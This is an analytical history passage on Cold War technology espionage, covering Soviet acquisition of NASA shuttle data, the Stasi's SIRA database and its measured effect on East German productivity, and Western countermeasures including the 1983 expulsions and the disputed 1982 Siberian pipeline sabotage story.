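The Soviet Union began developing its own reusable spacecraft in the mid-1970s. The orbiter, the winged part that carries the crew, later became known as Buran, or "snowstorm".

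Soviet collectors had extensive data on the American shuttle by 1971, according to the Director of Central Intelligence, but the aviation ministry's institute for engine design took little interest in it. By 1973 the same institute was translating hundreds of English-language documents on the orbiter, many with detailed technical charts. American analysts concluded from this and building work at Soviet factories that Moscow had decided in 1973 or 1974 to copy the orbiter with some modifications.

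The Soviets had the papers for about two years before the institute wanted them, so easy access alone had not created demand. The institute's interest probably changed because President Nixon approved the American shuttle in January 1972, which turned a collection of design studies into a rival's actual programme.

The material on the shuttle came mostly from NASA reports and from studies that NASA paid contractors to write. It covered nearly everything about the shuttle, including the airframe, materials, flight computers, propulsion and computer programs for analysing the design. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the material saved Soviet industry millions of rubles and years of research and testing.

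Electronic databases sped up the collectors' work. The Commerce Department's National Technical Information Service indexed and distributed reports from government research. An engineer who searched the index could learn that a useful report existed and request it by name. The service also held unclassified papers on the design and testing of the F-15, the B-52 bomber and the Sidewinder missile, so even closely guarded aircraft had some public record. Pentagon officials worried that a reader might work out secrets by combining enough harmless abstracts.

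The most valuable public data may have come from the shuttle's early flights. An orbiter heats very unevenly during reentry, and engineers need to know how hot each part of the surface gets to decide how much protection it needs. Ground tests can only approximate these temperatures. In June 1982 NASA released surface-heating measurements from the shuttle's second and third flights, and estimated that the data could save the Soviet Union the equivalent of $750 million in research.

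That is almost 14 times the Pentagon's $55 million figure for the F-18 documents, but the two are not comparable. The radar figure is an American conversion of a saving that Soviet officials had reported, while the shuttle figure is an American forecast of what the data could be worth to someone else. The intelligence agencies only "believed" that the Soviets had obtained the shuttle data, though doing so would not have required recruiting an engineer.

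### What Moscow still had to buy or steal

Public reports on the shuttle did not cover everything, and Moscow would pay well for some documents. The KGB collected material on the shuttle's systems and heat shielding, and the VPK set aside more than 50,000 rubles for papers on the orbiter's control system. That sum was a spending limit, so the collectors may have paid less or nothing. At the paper's purchasing-power rate, it was about $140,000, more than the $110,000 the Poles paid Bell.

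Soviet requests also listed the University of Kansas, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ohio State and Penn State as sources on electrohydraulic controls, the electrically commanded hydraulics that move an aircraft's control surfaces. The Soviet shuttle was one intended use. Both this request and the VPK's budget concerned controls, which may mean that NASA had published less detail about them than about the airframe.

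The Soviets collected some information in person. Weiss writes that they used the joint Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975 to gain intelligence access to the American space programme. A few weeks before the launch, counterintelligence officers began to suspect that one of the cosmonauts worked for the KGB. The Director of Central Intelligence listed NASA's headquarters and three of its research centres among the main targets for espionage.

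A factory that cannot make a spacecraft part gains little from a report on how the part performs. For its space programme as a whole, the Soviet Union legally bought numerically controlled machine tools and technology for making parts from metal powders. It almost certainly used illegal trade to get composite materials, computer-aided design systems, fibre optics and equipment for making rocket-engine casings.

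The Soviet Union also acquired technology through official cooperation. It ran more than 75 joint space projects with France over two decades, one of which gave Soviet engineers the components of a French imaging system used on the Salyut-7 space station. The radar and shuttle cases both fit the 1984 estimate's judgement that espionage mattered more per item but other routes mattered more in total, though the estimate gives no total value for either.

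### Was Buran a rejected NASA design?

In his account of how the CIA fed altered products to Line X, Weiss made the stranger claim that the Soviet shuttle "was a rejected NASA design". His only source was a conversation with James Fletcher, who ran NASA from 1971 to 1977 and again in the late 1980s.

The dates rule out the obvious meaning, that the Soviets designed their shuttle around a planted document. Weiss proposed the deception to the director of the CIA in January 1982, about eight years after Moscow had decided to copy the American orbiter. A Soviet prototype had appeared by early 1983, and a year was too short to redesign a spacecraft and build it.

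Buran also looked like the design NASA had accepted, since it was nearly identical to the American orbiter in shape and size. The main difference was that the Soviets put the big engines on the launch rocket, whereas the American orbiter carried its own. NASA had studied many layouts before choosing one, and Fletcher was in charge for part of that time. He may have meant that the Soviet arrangement reminded him of one NASA had rejected. This is a guess, but if it is right, his remark was about engineering and Weiss put it in the wrong list.

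American agencies could still have slipped flawed details into a project that was already under way. The Director of Central Intelligence thought Soviet designers trusted Western technology enough to adopt much of it without their usual testing. If anyone did sabotage Buran, the sabotage had little effect on its only flight. In November 1988 the orbiter went into orbit without a crew and landed safely under automatic control. Russia abandoned the programme in 1993, which limited the value of any savings from the American data.

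### The argument over open science

In 1982, while the Reagan administration was pressing to reduce Soviet access to university research, the National Academy of Sciences set up a panel to find out whether open science was a major source of technology leaks. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel, and intelligence officials briefed its members.

The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired much militarily useful American technology, but concluded that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the loss. Restricting them would also slow American research, which the panel considered a better source of security than secrecy.

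It recommended leaving nearly all university research open and classifying the small part that was plainly dangerous. It said limited restrictions might make sense in a narrow grey area between the two, if a technology met four conditions. The technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to use. It had to have direct military applications, or be dual-use and involve production methods. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. The United States had to be the only source, or the other sources had to be friendly countries with equally good controls.

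The Pentagon's 1985 paper disagrees. It describes Soviet use of scientific conferences as "not fortuitous, but carefully planned" and warns that some of the 2,000 or so Soviet-bloc citizens who came to the United States each year on non-tourist visits were probably collecting for the VPK. But its evidence against the visitors is thin. It compares the military research Moscow wanted from particular universities with the backgrounds of the Soviet-bloc scientists who visited them, and finds only a rough correlation. It also admits that little data showed specific scientists working to military orders.

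The evidence on conferences is stronger, and it shows that radar was not an entirely secret target either. Three of the seven meetings that the paper describes as useful to Soviet military projects helped with radar. Material from one, held by a society of American electrical engineers, improved a Soviet radar for detecting low-altitude targets, a problem close to the one the F-18 documents helped solve. KGB or GRU officers collected the material from all seven meetings. Counting only what Soviet academics brought home therefore underestimates what the Soviets gained from open science, because the intelligence services got the credit for much of what they collected in public.

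Even so, the Soviets valued all seven conferences at about 100 man-years of work, compared with more than a thousand for the F-18 documents. This supports the Corson panel's conclusion about scientific communication, the subject it was asked to study. But most of the shuttle papers were engineering reports that a government agency had written or commissioned for a particular machine, so the panel's conclusion about universities need not apply to NASA.

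To fix that leak, the Pentagon suggested screening public databases or limiting some of their contents to American and allied defence contractors, but it conceded that this might hold back American research too. The Director of Central Intelligence had the more modest aim of making Soviet collection of unclassified material slower and less certain by changing how agencies distributed that material.

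In September 1985, three days after the Pentagon released its paper, Reagan signed a directive that largely followed the Corson panel. The directive called for fundamental research to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and for the government to use classification if national security required controls. Its definition of fundamental research excluded industrial development and design, so it did not settle how much NASA should publish about a spacecraft.

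## East Germany's files: what stolen research was worth

Soviet officials estimated how much stolen technology saved on particular projects, such as fighter radars, but those figures are little help in judging its effect on Soviet industry as a whole. The evidence is better for East Germany, whose intelligence service logged the technical reports it received in a database that survived the Cold War. Two economists have compared those reports with the performance of East and West German industry.

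### Why Moscow used its allies

Intelligence officers from Moscow's allies drew less suspicion than Soviet officers, which helps explain how Polish intelligence could run William Bell as an agent in California for three years. Compensating these allies with economic favours or arms may also have saved Moscow some scarce foreign currency.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Moscow made more use of these services after the West responded with an embargo. This is one of the few direct links between a new Western restriction and a change in Soviet collection. But the change was in who did the collecting, and it does not show that Moscow wanted anything new.

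### The Stasi's technology sector

The HVA, the foreign arm of East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi), had a Sector for Science and Technology with about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988, roughly a quarter as many as Directorate T. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes how the sector worked, drawing partly on the historian Kristie Macrakis's study of the Stasi's files. One department covered energy, biology and chemistry, another electronics, and a third machine building and "embargo goods", so the Stasi evidently planned part of its collection around Western export controls. A separate department evaluated what they brought in.

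Most of its informants in the West were salaried men with engineering or science training, often in middle-ranking jobs. Peter Köhler worked for Texas Instruments. Dieter Feuerstein, an engineer at the aerospace company MBB, passed on top-secret military plans. Until 1961 the Stasi could send people west among the many East Germans emigrating. After the Berlin Wall went up, it relied more on recruiting at West German universities.

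East German companies gave the Stasi wish lists, much as Soviet design bureaus sent requests to the VPK. According to *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024), the Stasi also had offices inside some state-owned industrial groups, where senior employees suggested Western technologies and scientific publications to look for. One was at the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena. The firm received Stasi material worth more than 8 million West German marks between 1977 and 1989, although two business scholars had praised its ability to innovate under socialism.

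### What the database shows about timing

The database, called SIRA, survived the upheaval of 1989 by luck. It lists 189,725 items of scientific and technical information from 1968 to 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords. Half of the 2,968 informants sent four items or fewer, while the most productive, code-named Froebel, sent 5,344 in eight years from the East German embassy in Washington. At nearly two items a day, he was probably sending a good deal of published material.

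The yearly totals fell from 12,145 items in 1971 to 6,740 in 1979, during détente, and then rose to 15,658 in 1988, after the embargo that followed the invasion of Afghanistan. This is only a rough check, but it fits the idea that East Germany spied more when the West restricted trade.

But the rise was slow. From 1980 to 1982 the Stasi received about 8,000 items a year, fewer than the 8,500 it had averaged from 1976 to 1978. The largest increases came in 1987 and 1988, when East Germany was trying to build an advanced memory chip. The embargo may have had a delayed effect, since new informants take years to recruit and place, but the chip programme fits the timing better. The Polish and other allied services may also have reacted faster than the East Germans.

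### How Glitz and Meyersson measured the effect

Glitz and Meyersson examined whether East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. It rises when a factory produces more with the same workers and machines, for example by using a better production method.

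The study used the 2,000 most common keywords to sort the items into 16 industrial sectors. This worked for 151,627 items, two-thirds of which concerned computers and electronics. The sectors did not include military or aerospace work, although "military technology" was the second most common keyword. The study therefore leaves out some of the material that Western governments guarded most closely.

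Some of the sorting by sector looks doubtful. The paper translates the keyword *Muster* as "pattern" and assigns it to three sectors, but the word also means "sample", such as a stolen chip. Mistakes like this may help explain why furniture, jewellery and musical instruments appear to have attracted almost six times as many items per unit of output as machine building.

For each sector, the productivity gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. In simplified form, the main equation is:

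Change in gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received in the past three years ÷ output) + η × (difference in patenting) − θ × (current gap) + sector effect + year effect + error

The sector effect accounts for lasting differences between industries, and the year effect accounts for events that affected all industries at once. The patent term is a proxy for each country's own research. If espionage helped East Germany catch up, ρ should be negative.

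The 2017 estimate of ρ was −0.049, meaning that one more item per million euros of output narrowed the gap by about 5 percent over the following three years. A sector that received one standard deviation more information than usual (1.4 items per million euros) closed the gap by 6.9 percentage points on the logarithmic scale. Nearly all of the narrowing came from faster growth in the East, and there was no clear sign of harm to West German productivity.

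### How much difference it made overall

Glitz and Meyersson then simulated East Germany's economy without industrial espionage. In the 2017 version, its productivity in 1989 would have been about 6 percent lower. They say West Germany's lead would have been 6.3 percentage points larger, but by their own figures it would have grown by about 18 points, from 189 percent to about 207 percent.

Later versions gave larger effects. One draft of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) estimates that the productivity gap between East and West Germany would have been 9.5 percent larger without espionage. In the final version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) found that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower without it. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) restates this result, saying that espionage kept productivity about 15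 percent higher than it would have been.

The basic relationship hardly changed between versions. It was 6.9 percentage points per standard deviation in 2017 and 7.3 in a 2022 summary by the technology think tank ITIF, *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been*. The larger total probably comes mostly from changes to the simulation, so it depends heavily on assumptions about what East Germany would have done without its spies.

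Espionage looks very cheap on any of these figures. The American Economic Association puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The last head of the HVA told a parliamentary committee that the agency's operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year. That budget probably left out much of the cost, including factories' work adapting what they received.

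Horst Vogel, who ran the Stasi's technology sector for many years, put the benefits at about 300 million East German marks a year in the 1970s and more than 1.5 billion by the end of the 1980s. His estimates were lower than the economists', even though he had every reason to make his sector look useful.

### How well the result holds up

The Stasi may have collected most where the productivity gap between West and East Germany was about to change anyway. If West German firms were inventing a lot, for example, informants would have had more to steal just as the gap was widening. Glitz and Meyersson tested for this by comparing West Germany with 18 other developed countries that did not receive the Stasi's reports. The reports had no significant relationship with the productivity gap between West Germany and those countries.

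They also looked for changes in the flow of information that had little to do with the Stasi's plans. One method predicted each sector's reports from the informants who were already active in 1970. Another used the loss of productive informants, who had presumably often retired or changed jobs. In the 2017 version, these methods gave effects of −0.066 and −0.121, both larger than the main estimate.

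The result also held without the computer and electronics sector, with the estimate falling only to −0.043. It held with a separate trend for each sector, and with trade added to the equation.

With only 16 sectors, ordinary significance tests can make chance results look significant too often, so Glitz and Meyersson also report a stricter test in the online appendix to the published version. The main result passed easily, but the results from the two methods based on informants failed. If espionage had no effect, results as strong as those from the informant methods would still turn up about 15 percent of the time.

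The effect was also smaller over five-year periods, at −0.034, and no longer statistically significant. Without the computer sector it nearly disappeared. A lasting benefit should not shrink over longer periods, although the five-year test had fewer observations. The result also depended on dividing the number of items by a sector's output. There was no significant effect when the number was divided by the sector's workers instead, or left as a raw count.

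Espionage probably did raise East German productivity, but its size is much less certain than a figure like 13.3 percent suggests.

A small share of the material seems to have produced most of the benefit. Stasi evaluators gave their top rating to only 2.8 percent of the items they assessed, and these had by far the largest estimated effect. Items they rated "valuable" or "average", about 90 percent of the total, had no significant effect. Surprisingly, low-rated items did have a significant effect, so the ratings are not a perfect guide.

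### Did embargoed sectors benefit more?

The study does not separate embargoed sectors from others, so it cannot show whether spying brought greater benefits where the West withheld technology. Glitz and Meyersson write that East German industrial espionage was largely a response to Western embargoes, but they base this on the historical background and do not test it.

If espionage replaced blocked trade, it should have helped most in sectors where West Germany's imports, relative to output, most exceeded East Germany's. The study's closest test of this groups sectors by the size of that gap. It found no significant difference between the groups in how much espionage helped.

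That is weak evidence about the embargo, because imports are a poor measure of it. In the appendix, the largest import difference by far is in coking and petroleum, followed by leather and textiles. Computers and electronics, a main target of Western controls, ranks tenth of the 16 sectors. East Germany also lacked the foreign currency to buy many unrestricted goods.

### The one-megabit chip

In the 1970s the East German leadership decided to make the country a world leader in computer technology. It had some reason for confidence. By 1970 East German engineers had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the state firm Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year.

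The memory chip was much harder to obtain. On 27 November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit chip, which stores about a million bits. Macrakis traced his request through SIRA, and Glitz and Meyersson quote her account. The Stasi was supposed to fill the request in 1987, but the deliveries she lists came in 1988. In May a source code-named Zelter sent information on making highly integrated circuits, and a memory chip followed in June. In September another source, Joker, obtained the technology for the one-megabit chip. According to the records, the deliveries only partly met the request.

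These sources worked for the department that handled embargo goods, not the one for electronics. As with the Soviet copies of IBM computers, export controls affected how East Germany obtained the technology, but the leadership wanted an advanced chip because of its own ambitions.

In comments carried by the website OODA Loop, Macrakis argued that espionage reached its limits in the late 1970s and 1980s, when East Germany turned to advanced computing and the memory chip. Soviet engineers also struggled to copy chips, because a sample did not show them how to manufacture it. Macrakis also blamed secrecy, which she thought clashed with the openness science needs. She judged the Stasi's technology programme ultimately a failure, while Glitz and Meyersson considered it a success.

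### Why East Germany still fell behind in electronics

Both conclusions can be true, because a country can benefit from espionage and still fall further behind. The table restates the 2017 results, with East German productivity as a percentage of West Germany's.

| | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without espionage (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 sectors | 32 | 35 | 33 |
| Computers and electronics | 21 | 19 | 15 |

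The Stasi put most of its effort into electronics, but espionage only slowed the decline there. This may be partly because the sector was already so far behind. Glitz and Meyersson found that information had the largest effect where East Germany was closest to the Western level, and no significant effect where the gap was widest. Presumably, engineers who nearly understood a technology could use a stolen document at once, while others lacked the equipment or knowledge to do much with it.

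A country that copies technology also has to wait for someone else to invent it. Suppose Western productivity grows by 3 percent a year and the copying country follows the same path 20 years later. Its productivity is then 55 percent of the Western level. If spies cut the delay to 15 years, its productivity rises by about 16 percent, to 64 percent of the Western level. After that, the country grows no faster than before and stays 15 years behind. To take the lead, it would have to develop something the West did not have.

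Espionage may have made that less likely. In the 2017 study, a sector that received one standard deviation more information later filed fewer patent applications, a drop equal to about half the East German average. West German patenting did not change. The drop may overstate the damage to research, since engineers who copied a Western product had less to patent even if they worked just as hard. But it is consistent with Macrakis's view that stealing technology drew resources away from developing it.

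In the simulation, East Germany's own research would have made up for only about a quarter of the productivity lost without espionage. Copying was therefore a reasonable choice for managers who needed results within a few years. Meyersson calls it a way to keep up, but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

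## The Western response: expulsions, tighter controls and altered products

Soviet collectors left more than 2,000 of the VPK's requests for Western documents and machines unfilled each year. From the papers that Vetrov passed to France, Western governments learned what many of these requests were and who was trying to fill them. They apparently used this information to tighten controls on the items Moscow still lacked, expel the officers, and supply altered products that would fail, though the evidence for the altered products is much weaker.

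### New units and tighter controls

Before 1981 American intelligence agencies had treated the loss of technology as "a secondary priority, at best", according to the CIA's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981). In October 1981 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent the Senate intelligence committee a report on the problem. By then he had set up a centre inside the CIA to assess technology transfer and a committee to coordinate the other agencies. The Pentagon created its own groups to measure the damage and look for ways to tighten controls.

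Weiss writes that technology transfer became a top priority overnight once the dossier arrived. The dossier reached the CIA in August 1981, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*. But Casey and his deputy discussed the problem with the senators several times that year, so the dossier may have strengthened an existing interest.

Officials used what they knew of Soviet requests to decide what to protect. After the CIA briefed NASA's administrator, James Beggs, on Soviet collection, the CIA's deputy director wrote to him and welcomed his willingness to limit access to sensitive but unclassified publications and software. The deputy director expected Moscow to issue specific requests for each major NASA technology it decided to copy.

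CoCom governments also added selected items to their embargo list. The Office of the Secretary of Defense does not name them, but the product it most wanted to control was automatic test equipment, which could make up for poor quality in Soviet weapons factories. The Fairchild memory tester was one such machine. Most of the allied governments also took steps of their own, such as enforcing export law more strictly and screening Soviet-bloc scientists who applied to visit more closely.

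After 1981, Western officials chose what to control partly by looking at what Moscow had requested. This makes it harder to show that controls attracted espionage. If Soviet requests and Western controls overlapped more in the later 1980s than before, officials may have added controls in response to the requests.

On 17 January 1983, Reagan approved National Security Decision Directive 75, which made technology part of his general policy towards the Soviet Union. According to Weiss, the directive aimed to contain and reverse Soviet expansion, promote change inside the Soviet system, and negotiate agreements that served American interests. Its economic section stressed the need to control technology, and Weiss writes that the Farewell reports led the drafters to emphasise preventing its loss.

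Administration officials probably needed little persuading, since the dossier gave them evidence for a policy they already favoured. The administration had proposed stronger export controls in 1982, and Weiss describes colleagues on the National Security Council staff who hoped from the start that economic pressure would weaken the Soviet Union.

### The expulsions of 1983

Casey sent his deputy to Europe to warn NATO governments and their intelligence services about Line X. France then carried out the largest expulsion of 1983, ordering out 45 Soviet officials and two correspondents on 5 April. Western intelligence agencies had linked all of them to the KGB or the GRU. President Mitterrand had received a report on the Soviet network more than three months earlier, according to Time's *France humiliates Moscow by expelling 47 Soviet officials*. The Soviet news agency Tass called the decision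 "absolutely arbitrary", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets blast French expulsion of officials* reported.

The French interior ministry accused the 47 of systematically seeking scientific and technological information, especially on military subjects. According to French estimates in the US State Department's *Expulsions of Soviet Officials Worldwide, 1986* (1987), about 700 Soviet citizens in France held official passports, and counterintelligence officers thought a third of them were professional spies. On those numbers, France expelled only about a fifth of the suspected spies.

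The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted 141 Soviets expelled from 25 countries in 1983, many of them connected in some way to the Ministry of Foreign Trade. The State Department's study gives 135, while an earlier State Department figure, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984), was 147. The CIA's *Talking Points Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* gives close to 150 over about a year, more than three times the yearly average for 1975–80. The true number was probably higher than any of these, because many governments preferred to expel spies quietly.

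Many of the 141 expulsions in the Pentagon's count had nothing to do with stolen technology. Iran and Bangladesh expelled 18 people each, and both accused the Soviets of interfering in their internal affairs. Without those 36, the total is 105, which still includes GRU officers and people whom Western governments accused of trying to influence the peace movement.

Other cases clearly involved technology. Japan expelled a first secretary at the Soviet embassy who, with a Soviet engineer, had asked a senior employee of a computer company for secrets. They had offered him money to start a consulting firm as cover for smuggling. The embassy's science attaché, Dimitry Pankratov, reportedly left on the same flight. The Japanese press described him as the head of a 20-member KGB team that collected computer, ceramics and optical-fibre technology.

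Vetrov was not the only source behind the expulsions. The CIA was also sending the KGB defector Levchenko around the world to brief friendly governments on Soviet methods. But the expulsions were unusually widespread, which fits Weiss's account of a warning to the whole alliance. Polgar notes in *The KGB* that in 1983 every NATO member except Luxembourg expelled, detained or convicted people it identified as Soviet intelligence officers or agents.

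### A plan meant to survive exposure

In January 1982 Weiss proposed to Casey that American intelligence supply some of the items on the Soviet list. The CIA would choose products that Line X was looking for and prepare altered versions that would seem genuine when they reached the Soviet Union but fail later.

The obvious risk was that a double agent would warn the KGB. Weiss believed the United States would still win, because the Soviets were so suspicious that they would probably question and reject everything Line X collected. He called the plan a rarity in espionage because it would "succeed even if compromised". Casey liked the idea, and Reagan was enthusiastic.

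Weiss may not have been the first to consider something like this. In October 1981, three months before Weiss's proposal, Casey told the Senate that he was developing an "offensive counterintelligence program" against foreign efforts to acquire American technology abroad. He did not explain what it involved, and it could have meant recruiting Soviet officers rather than supplying them with faulty goods, but he was evidently considering more than export controls.

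The operation had several drawbacks, contrary to the argument that it could not lose. To pass inspection and run for a while, an altered product had to contain a good deal of working technology, which Soviet engineers could study. If the KGB had discovered the alterations, it would also have learned that the Americans had its request lists, which would have pointed investigators towards Directorate T while Vetrov was still alive. And because Vetrov stopped meeting his French contacts in February 1982, the CIA would have been working from increasingly outdated lists.

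One faulty machine also probably wouldn't have made the Soviets distrust everything they collected. Much of it was public, and an engineer could compare a NASA report with other published work. KGB veteran Mikhail Leontyev said the service thoroughly checked its secret purchases, according to The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. But if the Director of Central Intelligence was right that Soviet designers often skipped their usual tests on Western technology, altered products had a better chance of getting through, and the Soviets had more to lose by becoming suspicious.

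### What Weiss says the CIA delivered

According to Weiss, the CIA ran the operation abroad and the FBI handled the American side. The CIA's project leader and his colleagues compared the Farewell papers with export licence applications and other intelligence, then found ways to get altered products to KGB collectors. American companies helped prepare the goods.

Weiss describes the results in a few lines. Altered computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline. Defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon contributed misleading information on stealth aircraft, tactical aircraft and space defence. Weiss gives no dates or quantities, does not name the factories, and does not explain how anyone in Washington knew the chips had been installed.

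Press reports give some support to Weiss's account of the Pentagon's role. In 1986 Aviation Week reported that the Defense Department had been misrepresenting technical data on several projects for more than two years. Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* lists high-speed microchips, stealth aircraft and perhaps the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's proposed missile defence. But Weiss refers to Aviation Week's coverage, so the two sources are not fully independent. The false figures misled Congress and the American public as well as Soviet planners, and four senators took the matter to a Senate committee.

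Weiss claims that the operation was a great success and that the Soviets never detected it. His colleague Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who joined the National Security Council staff in January 1982, says the Soviets eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology and could not tell which of their equipment was sound. The accounts are hard to reconcile. Weiss had hoped to create general distrust, which would not have developed if nobody in Moscow noticed. If the Soviets did notice, somebody there should have left a record of it, and Weiss cites none.

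### The Siberian pipeline explosion

The most famous claim about the operation is that it blew up a gas pipeline in Siberia in 1982. The story became public more than 20 years later. William Safire, who had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon administration, told it in a column that the Taipei Times (2004) carried on 4 February. Reed's memoir, *At the Abyss*, followed on 9 March. Weiss had died the previous November, so reporters could not ask him about it.

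According to Reed, the Soviets needed sophisticated software to control the valves, compressors and storage facilities of a new trans-Siberian pipeline. The United States refused to sell it, so the KGB sent an officer to steal the code from a Canadian supplier. American intelligence knew about the plan from Vetrov's papers and, with Canadian help, altered the software before the theft. The program ran normally for a time, then changed the pump speeds and valve settings and raised the pressure far beyond what the pipeline's joints and welds could bear.

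Reed called the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". He wrote that American air defence commanders feared a missile launch or a small nuclear device, until Weiss told colleagues not to worry. He added that the explosion killed no one. The CIA had approved publication of these details, but that does not mean it confirmed them.

Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region of Siberia in 1982, called the story "rubbish". He told The Moscow Times that Reed seemed to be describing an accident about 50 kilometres from Tobolsk in April of that year. A government commission had blamed it on the builders, who had neither weighted the pipe down in the marsh nor put a bend in it to allow for changes in temperature. On a warm day the pipe rose out of the ground and expanded. At night it contracted and snapped, and the fire spread to a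 second pipeline 12 metres away.

The blaze was so large that airline pilots reported it, but the city of Chelyabinsk lost its gas for only a day. Pchelintsev said that neither pipeline was part of the line that supplied Western Europe, and that he knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

As a KGB officer, Pchelintsev had reason to deny that the CIA had fooled his service, and he could speak only for Tyumen. Still, his account is much more specific than Reed's, and researchers could check it against the commission's findings.

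The timing also counts against sabotage as the cause of the April accident. Weiss made his proposal only in January. In about three months, the CIA would have had to alter the software and get it to the KGB, and Soviet engineers would have had to install it and run it without trouble for a while. Reed dated the explosion to the summer, which allows a few more months but would still have been very quick. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) dates the explosion to around Halloween, even though it relies largely on Reed's recollections.

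Weiss's 1996 article also casts doubt on the story, because it mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no software or explosion. Secrecy may explain the omission, though it would be odd if he could write about the turbines and a tractor factory but not about the operation's greatest success.

Thomas Rid's book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* uses the explosion as an example of an attack that never occurred. A review of the book in Inside Story reports that declassified internal Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention it. This omission does not rule out sabotage, because engineers who never discovered the altered software would have recorded an accident. But they should still have recorded an enormous explosion, and the only one anyone has identified is the fire near Tobolsk. According to the review, technical experts also thought it would have been almost impossible to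 hide destructive code in the basic software of 1982. This objection is weaker because it depends on how carefully the Soviets inspected the software.

No American document has confirmed the explosion. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified government records, told the story as fact on its blog, Unredacted, in 2013, but admitted that it had found no primary sources for the explosion and had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Reed said that no one wrote memoranda of the discussions about how to use the Farewell material. That would explain why there are no records of the decision, but not why there are no satellite or air defence records of an event that had supposedly alarmed the White House.

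The explosion Reed describes probably did not happen. He or his source may have combined a real pipeline accident with a real plan to supply faulty equipment.

### Did Line X collapse?

Weiss wrote that Western governments expelled or compromised about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed, and that the heart of Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover". Reed went further, writing that the United States and its allies had dismantled the entire Line X network, in America and abroad.

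Reed's version is too strong. According to State Department figures in The Christian Science Monitor, the United States expelled only three Soviets for spying in 1983. Weiss's number of 200 is more plausible because it includes officers whom Western services had identified but not expelled. An identified officer could stay at his post, but he could hardly meet an informant if counterintelligence was following him.

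Line X probably suffered serious damage in Europe. It lost most or all of its large Paris group, and replacement officers would have needed years to recruit new informants. Losing informants may have hurt even more. One of them was Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at the West German aviation firm MBB, who had passed the KGB information on the Tornado fighter-bomber. He spied for 17 years, until 1984.

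But Line X still had officers to send abroad. A September 1985 paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense put the number abroad at nearly 300, though that figure may come from Vetrov's documents and so describe the years before the expulsions. However, the paper mentions the loss in Paris, so at least part of its description of Line X had been updated. It concluded only that Soviet intelligence faced "a more difficult operational environment".

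Better evidence comes from the people whom Western governments caught later. The table gives cases from the US State Department's study.

| Date | Country | Official position | What the Soviets reportedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1984 | Denmark | Two engineers in the embassy's commercial section | Embargoed electronics and computers |
| July 1985 | Belgium | Member of the trade mission | Scientific documents |
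| January 1986 | Italy | Embassy first secretary and an Aeroflot manager | Possibly information on the Tornado |
| June 1986 | Sweden | Trade representative | Industrial secrets |
| July 1986 | Switzerland | Embassy official | Computer technology and university research |
| August 1986 | United States | Science official at the United Nations | Robotics, computers and artificial intelligence |

The Italian case suggests that Moscow kept pursuing particular targets, since Italy had already expelled another Aeroflot manager in 1983 over microfilmed plans of the same aircraft. In the American case, the FBI arrested Gennadiy Zakharov, a KGB officer who had paid an informant thousands of dollars. The informant was working undercover, so the arrest shows that the KGB was still trying to collect technology in New York, but not that it was succeeding.

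Only Zakharov appears in the study as a KGB officer. The others may have worked for the GRU or the trade ministry, so the table is stronger evidence of continued Soviet collection than of Line X's recovery.

The yearly number of expulsions depended largely on what defectors revealed, so it is a poor guide to how much spying went on. It fell from 135 in 1983 to 19 in 1984, then rose to 57 in 1985. Britain expelled 36 of the 57, 31 of them after Oleg Gordievsky, the head of the KGB's London office, defected. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain expels 25 Soviets on espionage charges* reported that some of their spying was probably industrial and scientific. The State Department's list includes a third secretary for science and technology, whom Britain expelled that April, and a technical attaché, who left in September.

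Even if Line X had collapsed completely, the Soviet programme would have continued. Weiss concedes that some military intelligence officers escaped exposure, but this understates what was left. The GRU had far more officers abroad than Line X and may always have been the more productive service. East Germany's Stasi increased its collection in the late 1980s, and Toshiba's propeller machines were arriving in the Soviet Union within months of the French expulsions. Line X in Western Europe probably took years to recover, if it ever did, but Moscow kept getting Western technology through its other collectors.

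## Did withholding draw the espionage? The Cold War cases compared

Moscow lost many of its intelligence collectors in the expulsions of 1983, but Soviet factories and design bureaus still wanted Western technology. Much of the best material they received was subject to Western export controls, which has three possible explanations.

The attraction explanation is that withholding a technology made it a target. Soviet officials may have learned from a ban what the West considered valuable and sent collectors after products they would otherwise have ignored. The common-cause explanation is that the West restricted a technology and the Soviets requested it for the same reason, its military value. The channel-shift explanation is that Soviet engineers wanted the same things before and after a ban, and the ban only shifted the work of getting them from buyers to smugglers and spies.

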